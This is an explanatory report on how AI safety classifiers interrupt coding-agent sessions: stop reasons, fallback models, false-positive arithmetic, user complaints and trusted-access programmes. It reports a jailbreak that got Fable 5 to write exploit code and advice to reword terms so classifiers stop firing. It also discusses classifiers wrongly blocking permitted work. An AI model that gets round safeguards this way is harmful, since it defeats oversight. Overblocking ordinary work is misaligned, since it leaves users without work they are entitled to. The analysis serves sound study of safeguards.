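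In Managed Agents, the session goes idle after a blocked request, and Anthropic warns that the stop reason can then be "end_turn". Anthropic's *Session event stream* lists the same value for an agent that has finished its work and for one that the user has interrupted. To identify a blocked request, developers need to check a second field for the word "refusal". A dashboard that treated every "end_turn" as success could show the login repair as complete when the classifier had stopped it halfway.

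Other companies' software can also mislabel a block. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a user of the code editor Cursor posted the details of an Anthropic block. The message named Anthropic, but the error code was "ERROR_OPENAI", so a program that sorted errors by code would have attributed the block to OpenAI.

Many agents delegate parts of a task to subagents, which are separate runs of a model that report back to the main agent. In older versions of Claude Code, if a subagent's request failed permanently, the harness passed the error text to the main agent as if it were the subagent's result, according to Anthropic's list of Claude Code errors. The main agent could then have mistaken the error for a finding. Current versions report that the subagent ended early, and the main agent decides what to do about the unfinished work.

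Subagents can still surprise users because they behave differently from the main conversation. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes a setting that makes Claude Code ask before it switches models. Under this setting, a flagged request in the main conversation makes the agent pause for an answer, but a flagged request in a subagent makes the subagent fail without pausing. With automatic switching, the subagent continues on the fallback model while the main session stays on its original one. The documentation describes a notice for switches in the main conversation but does not mention one for subagents.

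Developers who build their own harness can leave a similar gap. Anthropic's fallback setting applies to a single request and does not carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so the main agent may have a fallback model while its subagents have none.

Automatic retries can also cause trouble. They work well after a dropped connection but rarely after a block. Each attempt counts against the developer's rate limits and, in some categories, costs money. Anthropic recommends a separate retry limit for each request, because one instruction can produce several refusals when an agent has subagents. It also warns that error-recovery code often re-sends a request without its fallback setting.

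Fallback can fail. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the service returns the original refusal and suggests a model to try directly. Claude Code also shows the refusal if an organisation's list of permitted models excludes the fallback model. Anthropic suggests that developers log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, then set an alert on the difference between the two counts. A growing difference means more blocked requests are going unanswered.

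### Sessions that stay blocked

Because the harness sends the earlier conversation with every new request, whatever triggered the classifier usually reaches it again at the next step. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers using Claude Code had even simple follow-up messages rejected and had to start new sessions. An independent guide, yurukusa's *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (2026), describes the same pattern, in which every message after the first block is also blocked. These are users' accounts, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they fit Anthropic's instructions, which require developers to remove or rephrase the part that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, before continuing with the same model.

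In a chat, the user can often edit the last message and try again. This is harder with an agent, because the developer may have typed only the first message, and going back to it means losing everything the agent has learned since. The trigger may also be something she never wrote, such as the old penetration-test report the agent opened at step 5.

A classifier can fire before the agent has done anything. Claude Code's first request includes the project's standing instructions and the state of its files, and material about security or biology there can be enough to trigger fallback. Anthropic suggests restarting with customisations switched off to see whether they are the cause. This test cannot rule out the project itself, because Claude Code still sends the model the project's folder names and the state of its files.

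Falling back to a weaker model lets the session continue, but the flagged text remains in its context. Anthropic warns that the classifier may fire again if the user switches back to Fable 5. Many sessions will probably finish on the weaker model. The effect on the work depends on how much worse that model is at the task, which benchmarks can measure.

Claude Code can switch a biology session to another model only once. Biology requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag now go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own biology classifiers but no fallback model for biology, so the next biology request flagged after the switch is refused.

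If the session contains text that triggers a separate safety filter, that filter can also block auto mode's request to its own classifier, leaving auto mode without a verdict. Claude Code then denies the action and tells the agent that the denial was not a judgement about the action and that it should move on to other tasks. Older versions gave the same message as when the classifier had judged an action unsafe, so an agent could have concluded that a harmless command was dangerous.

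### What the block leaves behind

Stopping a model does not reverse its earlier actions. The Cursor user had asked Opus 4.7 to repair files saved with the wrong text encoding. The agent had found more than 160 of them and was starting the repairs when the classifier blocked it. The report doesn't give the number of files already changed, which the user would have needed to know before trying again.

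Files are fairly easy to recover if the project uses version control, which keeps earlier copies. Databases can be harder. A database transaction groups changes so that they take effect together or not at all. If a classifier stops the agent before it commits an open transaction, the changes are not final, but the database may block other programs from editing the same records until the connection closes or someone cancels the transaction.

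Saving the agent's workspace does not fix this. When a session goes idle in Managed Agents, Anthropic stores a checkpoint of its sandbox, the isolated computer the agent works on, including all files and installed packages. The agent can resume from that checkpoint later, but the checkpoint also contains the half-finished changes, and it can't restore a database or server outside the sandbox.

The harness also has to avoid repeating actions. When a server error interrupts a response after the model has completed a tool call, Claude Code keeps the completed call and continues from its result, because sending the request again could run the same command a second time. Developers who write their own code for retrying after a block need to be just as careful with actions such as payments, though they can safely repeat a file search.

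A second model has to continue a plan it did not make. It receives the user's instruction and the earlier tool calls with their results, but normally not the first model's private reasoning. Opus models cannot read Fable 5's reasoning, so Anthropic's service removes it. If that reasoning included a plan to test a change before making it permanent, Opus 4.8 has to infer the plan from the commands alone.

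The fallback model may also lack part of the interrupted answer. When a block cuts off a streamed answer, the fallback model receives the text produced so far, but not the reasoning or tool calls. Without streaming, it receives none of the answer and starts again. Starting again avoids building on flagged material, but the fallback model may repeat work or choose a different approach.

Clearing the conversation can let a stuck session continue, but it also removes the agent's record of what it has changed. A harness should therefore save a list of completed actions elsewhere before clearing the conversation.

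### A good and a bad recovery

Suppose the developer's first scan, at step 23, goes through. It shows that the authentication service is listening on port 9443, while the login page is trying port 8443. The old port number is in two places. At step 24, the agent corrects it in the login page's configuration file. At step 25, it opens a database transaction and corrects the number in a settings table, planning to commit the change after confirming that the service answers. At step 26, the classifier fires as the agent starts to write a second scan command.

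A well-built harness reads the stop reason, finds a refusal in the `cyber` category and does not run the unfinished command. It saves a list of the changes so far, then sends the request to Opus 4.8 with a note that one file has changed and a transaction is still open. Opus 4.8 checks both, confirms the port from the service's log and commits the change. The developer comes back to a working login page and a message that a different model took over at step 26 because of a cybersecurity flag. If Opus 4.8 had also refused, the harness could have cancelled the transaction, restored the file and told her that the repair was unfinished.

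A poorly built harness checks only the status code and the text. When it receives a success code with no text, it treats this as a glitch and sends the same request three more times. After the fourth refusal, it marks the task as complete. The configuration file now has the new port, but the settings table still has the old one, and the open transaction blocks other programs from changing the setting.

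When the developer returns, she sees that the task is complete, but logins still fail. She asks the agent what it changed. The harness sends her question along with the whole session, including the first scan, and gets another refusal. She clears the conversation and starts again. The new agent answers her, but it has no record of the edited file or the open transaction.

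## How often are harmless tasks interrupted?

In the login session, a single flag at step 26 left the repair half finished. A mistaken flag may be very unlikely on any one check, but an agent's session can contain dozens of checks, so someone who runs agents all day can still be interrupted often.

### How small error rates add up

Let p be the chance that a classifier wrongly flags one harmless action. The action then passes with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, all n checks in a session pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore:

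1 − (1 − p)^n

Auto mode, for example, wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. With p = 0.4%, the formula gives these results:

| Checks in the session | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 200 | 55% |

For short sessions, multiplying the false positive rate by the number of checks gives a close estimate of the chance of an interruption (10 × 0.4% = 4%). For long sessions it overestimates, because some sessions have several false positives but count only once. To keep the chance at 1% over 100 checks, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% per check, 40 times lower than auto mode's.

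If a classifier interrupts 5% of sessions, someone who runs 20 sessions has a 64% chance of at least one interruption.

Real checks are not independent, though. A document that triggers the classifier once stays in the record and will probably trigger it again. The risk of interruption also depends on the subject of the session. It is almost zero for a developer adjusting the colours of a web page but high at every step for one testing a firewall.

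If the average rate per check stays the same, this clustering lowers the share of sessions with a false positive. Suppose one session in ten involves security work and has a 4% false-positive rate per check, while the other nine have none. The average is still 0.4%. After 100 checks per session, the classifier has interrupted 98% of the security sessions but only about 10% of all sessions, compared with 33% under the formula.

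In the other direction, the error rate may rise as a session grows, because the classifier has more text to react to and weak signs of danger accumulate. If the rate is 0.4% for the first 50 checks and 1.2% for the next 50, the chance of at least one false positive is 55%. A provider that measures its error rate on short conversations will miss this increase. So the formula probably overstates the share of sessions affected when p is an average over real agent work, and it may understate it when p comes from tests on single requests.

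### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

When misuse is much rarer than the 1 harmful session in 200 of the earlier example, almost every flag can be wrong. If 100 of a million sessions are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags will be correct.

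Catching all 100 harmful sessions would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% of harmless sessions to just under 0.01%. If each session has 100 independent checks, that allows about one false positive per million checks.

A provider may still be right to accept so many false alarms. In this example, it interrupts about 105 harmless sessions for every harmful one it catches, which is worthwhile if preventing one harmful session matters more than avoiding 105 interruptions. Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology, where it thinks misuse could be catastrophic. The argument is weaker for common security tasks, especially if a blocked attacker can get the same help from another model.

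Rare misuse also makes a provider's overall trigger rate a better estimate of its false-positive rate. If classifiers fire in 5% of sessions and only 0.1% of sessions are harmful, then at least 4.9 of those 5 percentage points come from harmless sessions. The two rates are then almost the same, at least if dual-use work counts as harmless.

### What the published rates count

Anthropic has published rates for three units for Fable 5. The last row is for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal.

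| Rate | Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Single requests | Harmless requests, sent without a system prompt, that Fable 5 refused |
| Under 5% | Sessions | Sessions of any kind in which the safeguards triggered |
| 20.9% | Benchmark runs | Terminal-Bench runs that hit a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 |

The last rate is about 2,000 times the first. The hidden safeguard on AI-development work affected 0.03% of traffic, but that figure uses a different unit and cannot be compared directly with any of these rates.

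The number of checks cannot explain the whole difference between 0.01% and 20.9%. At a rate of 0.01% per check, a run would need more than 2,300 independent checks to reach a 20.9% chance of a false positive. At a rate of 0.47%, it would need only 50. So each check in a Terminal-Bench run is probably much more likely to produce a false positive than a check of a harmless request in the single-request test.

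There are good reasons to expect this. The single-request test covers subjects in Anthropic's usage policy, and a person can make the purpose of a harmless question obvious, but an agent's commands rarely include their purpose. The question "How do I check which ports are open on my own server?" makes it clear that the user owns the server, while the scan command at step 23 contains only an address and some options. The agent also brings in files and command output that the test's authors didn't choose.

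Testing without the system prompt, the standing instructions a product sends to the model before the user's first message, removes another source of false positives. In a coding agent, those instructions come with tool descriptions and project details, any of which may trigger a classifier. A test without them is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it omits much of the classifier's input in a real session.

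Refusal tests may also measure the model's own training more than the classifiers around it. For example, the summary of the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. It also reports that the company had temporarily widened the classifiers' safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests they block as a precaution, while it worked on their false-positive rate.

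In a test reported in the same system card, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of any model Anthropic evaluated, but Anthropic ran that test without the additional safeguards it applies in production. In production, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A security engineer who relied on the test result would expect far more help from Opus 5.5 than she would get.

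The session rate is closer to what users experience because it covers real use with the classifiers on. But Anthropic's published average counts a one-question chat the same as an agent session that runs overnight. In a hypothetical example, 90% of sessions are short chats, of which 1% trigger a classifier, and 10% are long agent runs, of which 35% do. The overall rate is 4.4%, so a provider could truthfully report "less than 5%" while its classifiers interrupted more than a third of agent runs. The launch figure and the 20.9% on Terminal-Bench can therefore both be accurate.

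### What interruptions did to a benchmark score

Terminal-Bench also gives some idea of how much the interruptions affect the work. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with safeguards off, completed 88.0% of the runs, Fable 5 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Digital Applied (2026) notes that the system card attributes Fable 5's slightly lower score than Mythos 5 to fallback, not to a difference in ability.

A simple way to check this is to treat Fable 5's score as a mixture. Assume that the 79.1% of runs without a refusal succeeded as often as Mythos 5, and that the 20.9% with one succeeded as often as Opus 4.8 does when it starts from the beginning. The expected score is:

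0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%

Fable 5 scored 2.6 percentage points less than that. One possible reason is that switching models mid-task itself makes success less likely, since Opus 4.8 has to continue without the first model's reasoning. If switching accounts for the whole shortfall, the interrupted runs succeeded only about 70% of the time.

But the classifiers react to text that resembles security work, so the interrupted runs are not a random sample. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on security work. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do equally well on runs without a refusal, Fable 5's full deficit of 3.7 points comes from the 20.9% of runs that were interrupted, and it must have scored about 18 points below Mythos 5 on those runs. Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points across the whole benchmark, but it could easily trail by more on the flagged tasks.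 In that case, it might have done as badly as Fable 5 if it had handled those tasks from the start.

Chance could also explain the shortfall. Anthropic generally averages its scores over five trials, and the benchmark has about 90 tasks, which makes about 450 runs per model. The standard error, a measure of how much a score s would vary by luck over N runs, is √(s(1 − s)/N). For Fable 5's score, this is about 1.7 percentage points. The predicted score also has an error, of about 1.3 points, because it comes from two measured scores. Together they give a standard error of about 2.1 points for the difference:

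√(1.7² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.1

The shortfall of 2.6 points is only 1.2 times this error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, more than one time in five. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a gain of about 1.6 points to a loss of about 6.8 points.

This calculation treats every run as independent, but all three models attempted the same tasks, so some of the chance variation from the choice of tasks cancels out when their scores are compared. If that halved the variance, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, and the shortfall would still not be statistically significant by the usual standard. To find out whether switching does harm, Anthropic could rerun the tasks that triggered a fallback, with Opus 4.8 starting from the beginning in one set of runs and taking over at the point of the refusal in another.

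The drop in score was modest because fallback let many of the interrupted runs finish successfully. If every refusal had ended the run, as happens in the API when a developer has not set up fallback, Fable 5 would have scored about 70%. A benchmark score with fallback measures how well the whole system completes the task, so developers also need the 20.9% interruption rate to know how often the classifiers will fire.

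The 20.9% figure also doesn't apply to coding in general. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench at maximum effort, a setting that produces more reasoning and often longer runs. Other kinds of work may trigger the classifiers much less often, or every time. For example, ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program without its source code, and Fable 5's cyber classifiers block this core task outright. This is presumably because it resembles reverse engineering, in which people study a finished program to find out how it works. Attackers do this to find flaws, but engineers also do it to replace old software whose source code has been lost. These engineers can't use the average rate of under 5% of sessions to predict how often their own work will be interrupted.

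### How the rates have changed since launch

Fable 5's classifiers were at their broadest when it launched in June 2026. The next day, the question "What is protein?" moved a conversation to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Within days, Fable 5 answered the question normally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

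Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, after the US government applied export controls to it, and restored access on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, discovered by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

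This trade-off is hard to assess without that number. Anthropic reports that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that all eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Blocking this one behaviour therefore prevented little harm directly, while disrupting the work of ordinary programmers.

Anthropic blocks some harmless material as a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Many jailbreaks shift the classifier's boundary only slightly. If the classifier also blocks a wide range of harmless material, a small jailbreak exposes only some of that material, and an attacker needs a much stronger one to reach anything dangerous. This is a reasonable defence against unknown attacks, but it makes some false positives deliberate. A more accurate classifier will not remove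 them unless Anthropic also narrows the margin.

Anthropic says Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than those of the older Fable 5, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5*. Thezvi suspects that Anthropic had improved the classifiers but could not give Fable 5 the same improvements because of the company's dispute with the White House. This is speculation, but it would explain why the newer model got better classifiers first.

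In August, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. The team rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit goes to people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Professional researchers benefit much less because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallback.

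Fable 5.1 came next and produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cybersecurity, and gave a similar reason for the temporary margin on Opus 5.5. Better classifiers therefore don't always lower the false-positive rate, because a provider may block more when a model becomes more capable.

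The latest figures are for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. A provider can always reduce false positives by letting more harmful requests through, but Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

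If cybersecurity and biology accounted for all the blocks, these three percentages imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. That fits the ordinary work of coding agents, which includes scanning networks, reading logs and looking for bugs.

A 55% fall in blocks is good news, but it does not show how many sessions the classifiers still interrupt. If they interrupted 4% of sessions with Fable 5.1, and interrupted sessions also fell by 55%, the rate with Fable 5.2 would be 1.8%. If the rate started at 1%, it would now be 0.45%. But interrupted sessions may not fall by the same percentage as blocks, because one session can produce many blocks when the text that triggered the first stays in the record. If 100 sessions have five blocks each and an update removes four from each, blocks fall by 80%, but the classifiers still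 interrupt all 100 sessions.

For the same reason, the improvements cannot be multiplied together to get a current rate for Fable 5.2. The August figure counts biology fallbacks on Fable 5, while the November figure counts blocks on a later model and compares them with Fable 5.1. The 85% figure is for another model, Opus 5. All three figures indicate fewer interruptions.

### What is missing from the figures

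A developer who wants to leave an agent running overnight needs to know how often classifiers interrupt harmless sessions of similar length on similar work. Anthropic's launch announcement, its June 30 post on Fable 5's return and its August post on biology do not give that rate. Together they give an overall trigger rate, a warning that false positives would increase and a relative fall in one subject.

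The overall rate also doesn't show how interruptions are spread among users. A rate of 5% could mean that every user has one session in 20 interrupted, or that 5% of users have every session interrupted and the rest have none. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because false positives cluster strongly by subject. Publishing the share of users affected, alongside the share of sessions, would settle this.

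Measuring false positives takes more work than counting flags, because someone has to judge whether flagged sessions were harmless. But reviewers could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 5 percentage points from a random sample of 400 flagged sessions. Anthropic already keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days in most cases, and says this is partly to reduce false positives. Reviewers would need to record separately whether each session was harmless and whether it fell within the classifier's intended scope, since dual-use research can be harmless and still in scope.

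Publishing a trigger rate for each of many narrow topics could help attackers find the classifier's boundary. Rates by product or session length carry much less of this risk because they would reveal little about how to phrase a harmful request.

Until providers publish false-positive rates, developers can estimate their own by logging every refusal and fallback and checking which were mistakes. Even after 100 similar sessions with no false positives, a developer can conclude only that the rate for that kind of session is probably below 3%.

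## What do wrong interruptions cost, and what reduces them?

In a false-positive rate, a short delay and a lost night's work each count as one error. The harm is visible only in individual cases. Most public cases are programmers' complaints on the issue trackers (public lists of reported faults) for two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These complaints show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often, because nobody reports the sessions that went well and many people who are blocked never write about it.

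### Complaints about Codex

In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on his personal blog, Vaughan counts at least ten substantial complaints about Codex between April and July 2026. Users reported blocks on server administration, maintenance of their own code and defensive security work. One wrote that the classifiers made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defence against attackers. *Codex Security Says "This Content Can't Be Shown"?*, a guide by the software vendor Aident, describes another case, in which Codex stopped partway through scanning a user's own Python project for flaws.

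OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the classifiers may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It predicts that the safeguards will affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gives no figure.

Vaughan's explanation of the errors is weaker than his evidence that they occurred. He argues that the classifier reacts to words such as "token" and "payload" and ignores who owns the system. According to him, a request to fix one's own login code scores about as high as a request to bypass someone else's, but he doesn't say how he obtained the scores.

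The best-known incident involved a different system, the approval reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer, also known as Guardian, as a separate agent that can give or refuse this approval in the user's place. According to Vaughan, version 0.144.0 of Codex gave Guardian new instructions on July 9, and Guardian began to treat ordinary pushes (uploads of code changes) to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions on July 13.

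The release note Vaughan quotes confirms that OpenAI rolled back a "prompting regression" in the reviewer, but it mentions neither pushes nor data theft. He cites the faulty version's own release notes for the pushes, but those are unlikely to list faults that users discovered later. His account is plausible, because a push sends code to another server and the reviewer is supposed to stop data leaks, but it rests on his post alone.

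OpenAI tested an earlier version of the reviewer on its staff's sessions from March. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the out-of-sandbox actions that users had approved, so it would have denied about 1 in 110. Some of those denials may have been right, since Trębacz and colleagues note that users sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand. The same test on the July instructions should have shown whether the reviewer rejected ordinary pushes, if the sample included any.

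### Complaints about Claude Code

yurukusa links to complaints from three kinds of work. One concerns an engineer loading firmware, the software built into a device, onto circuit boards. Another concerns routine system audits, where a single command that printed a 17,000-line blocklist seems to have been enough to trigger the classifier. In the third, a developer was hardening their own software against attack. The guide also cites a count by The Register, a technology news site, in which complaints rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026. The number of users may have risen too, so this does not show that the classifier became ten times worse.

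Other complaints don't involve security work. In the forum thread *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a Cursor user reported blocks on requests to change a setting from true to false. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports complaints about blocks on computational biology and cybersecurity teaching materials. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, one bug report after the launch of Fable 5 described a blocked session in which the user had typed only "hello!"

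Users can only guess at the causes. The guide to the firmware and audit cases attributes the blocks to security vocabulary that builds up over a session, and recommends keeping it out. But in *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, a page about a wave of blocks in June, yurukusa says rewording won't help because even "hi" can trigger a block. Yurukusa also sells a monthly digest about problems with Claude Code, so the pages may exaggerate how serious those problems are.

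In July, Anthropic published a list that helps distinguish mistaken blocks from intended ones. The list covers Fable 5, so it is only a rough guide to complaints about earlier models. Anthropic counts debugging, IT administration, defensive configuration and incident response as benign, and any block on them as a probable false positive. By that standard, the blocks on system audits and hardening were errors. Anthropic intentionally blocks general users from penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

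The developer's port scan falls in between. Network administration is on the benign list, but scanning publicly accessible systems counts as "low-risk dual use". Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but still block a large fraction.

### What the errors cost

Users have documented lost sessions, but nobody has published a total for the time or money involved. A rough estimate for the login session suggests that the developer's time costs more than the tokens. It assumes the record grows evenly to 150,000 tokens by step 26, where the classifier fires and the developer has to start again. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, the blocked request would cost $1.50. Repeating the 25 earlier steps would cost about $19 in input, before any discount for text the service has stored. Losing half an hour would add $50 if her time is worth $100 an hour.

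Wrong interruptions do more harm when nobody is watching. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. If the reviewer made independent mistakes on 0.9% of actions, the chance of three in a row would be about one in a million. But a reviewer that mistakes code pushes for theft will deny every push, so an agent that tries three times in a row does no more work that night. It may stop sooner, because Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. The July fault could therefore have ended many unattended runs, although there is no public count.

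Frequent interruptions can also make users less safe. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that began with "python", and that others had switched off the sandbox's restrictions altogether. They did this to avoid approval requests, but wrong denials give users the same reason to turn a safeguard off.

Wrongly flagged requests can also slow a user's later sessions. When an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on everything the account sends to two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. If the developer's work on the login fault on Monday triggers these checks, an unrelated task on Tuesday could be slower. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests, but it still used account-level checks for GPT-5.6.

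Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes a whole company losing access in April 2026, when it lost more than 60 accounts and could appeal only through a Google form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, apparently because the ban was a false positive. An automated system probably caused the ban, but it isn't clear that this was a classifier of the kind that interrupts sessions.

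Providers may also lose customers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His business benefits when people use several models, so this is weak evidence of a wider trend.

Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, makes a broader claim, that the people who most need AI for defence are the most likely to be blocked. Complaints come disproportionately from security and infrastructure engineers, and Vaughan gives examples of blocked work such as assessing a known flaw in a software library. These complaints show that the classifiers hinder defenders, but not that they hinder defenders more than attackers, because that comparison also requires measuring how often they stop attackers. Vaughan also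 advises programmers to write "credential leak" instead of "token exfiltration". If that wording helps programmers avoid interruptions, attackers could use it too.

### Biologists and the broad fallback

Biologists lost access to Fable 5 more because of Anthropic's policy than because of classifier errors. At launch, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger the classifier. Another user asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research.

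These users kept the model they already had, so they lost the extra help that Fable 5 could have given. That help seems to have been substantial, since Anthropic reports that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. No independent group has measured how much research the fallback delayed.

Fallback also makes research harder to reproduce, because two runs of the same analysis may use different models. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, advises researchers to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis with important consequences.

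### The case for accepting wrong blocks

Anthropic argues that one missed attack may outweigh many wrong blocks, which could justify using even a very inaccurate classifier. Suppose a wrong block costs $100 and stopping a harmful session prevents $1 million of damage. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than about 1 in 10,000 flagged sessions is harmful, a threshold that a classifier would easily meet even if 99% of its flags were wrong.

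The result depends on how much damage the block prevents. If 99 attackers in 100 would get the same help from another model, the expected benefit falls to $10,000 and about 1 flag in 100 has to be correct. The case for broad blocking is therefore strongest where the model offers help attackers can't find elsewhere. Anthropic believes this is true of Fable 5 in biology, where its tests showed the model could give a malicious actor significant help.

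In biology, intent is also hard to judge from the request. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only the laboratory steps might not distinguish this from work on a poison.

Anthropic also defends the broad block by estimating that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone. If the choice was between a broad block and no release, programmers gained a better model and biologists lost little. But this justifies a broad block only while the company is working on a narrower one. Fortune reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped the company could tune them over time.

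### Narrower classifiers

Retraining has since reduced the number of blocks. Besides the 85% fall in biology fallbacks, Anthropic expected some users of Fable 5.1 to see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers account-level signs of trustworthiness, which could help a classifier distinguish between two people who run the same command.

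More precise classifiers don't help a virologist or penetration tester whose work the provider intends to block. These professionals need a way to show who they are.

### Who can get trusted access

At launch, only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic has since opened the model's successors, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, to people it approves under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* began as a way for security professionals to keep using GPT-5.3-Codex for high-risk work, and is now called Daybreak.

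| Tier | Who can qualify | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
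| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the Astra model, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. Red Team Access has a two-week target, which the company is currently missing because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government.

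The rules leave out some legitimate professionals. An independent penetration tester cannot get Red Team Access as an individual. A one-person firm would need a credential in its own name, such as recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, because the other route requires at least two certified testers. Security firms also need separate approval before they use the programme for clients. Anthropic excludes its free plan, and most customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock cannot join yet.

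OpenAI requires a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key for individual access to Daybreak. People under 18 and people in unsupported regions cannot join. OpenAI lets enterprises request access for a whole team, so Vaughan appears to be wrong that every team member has to verify separately.

Neither programme fits the developer with the login fault very well. Anthropic says everyday development doesn't require verification, and it designed Defense Access mainly for people who regularly do security work. She runs a port scan perhaps twice a year. She could apply with a photo ID and a description of her work, but narrower classifiers would help her more.

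Both companies warn that approved users may still be blocked from doing permitted work. OpenAI also removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals after a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August that the company was setting up an access programme for Mythos-class models with the US government, and that the first participants had joined. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was still open by invitation only in September, according to IntuitionLabs.

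### Appeals and charges

Appeals mostly help future users. Anthropic uses reports of wrong blocks to narrow its classifiers. OpenAI has a thumbs-down button for the same purpose, but pressing it does not lift the extra checks on an account. When clearly harmless work is repeatedly blocked, OpenAI advises users to send its support team the exact message, the time and the request ID. The support team cannot overturn a failed Daybreak verification or explain the checks behind it.

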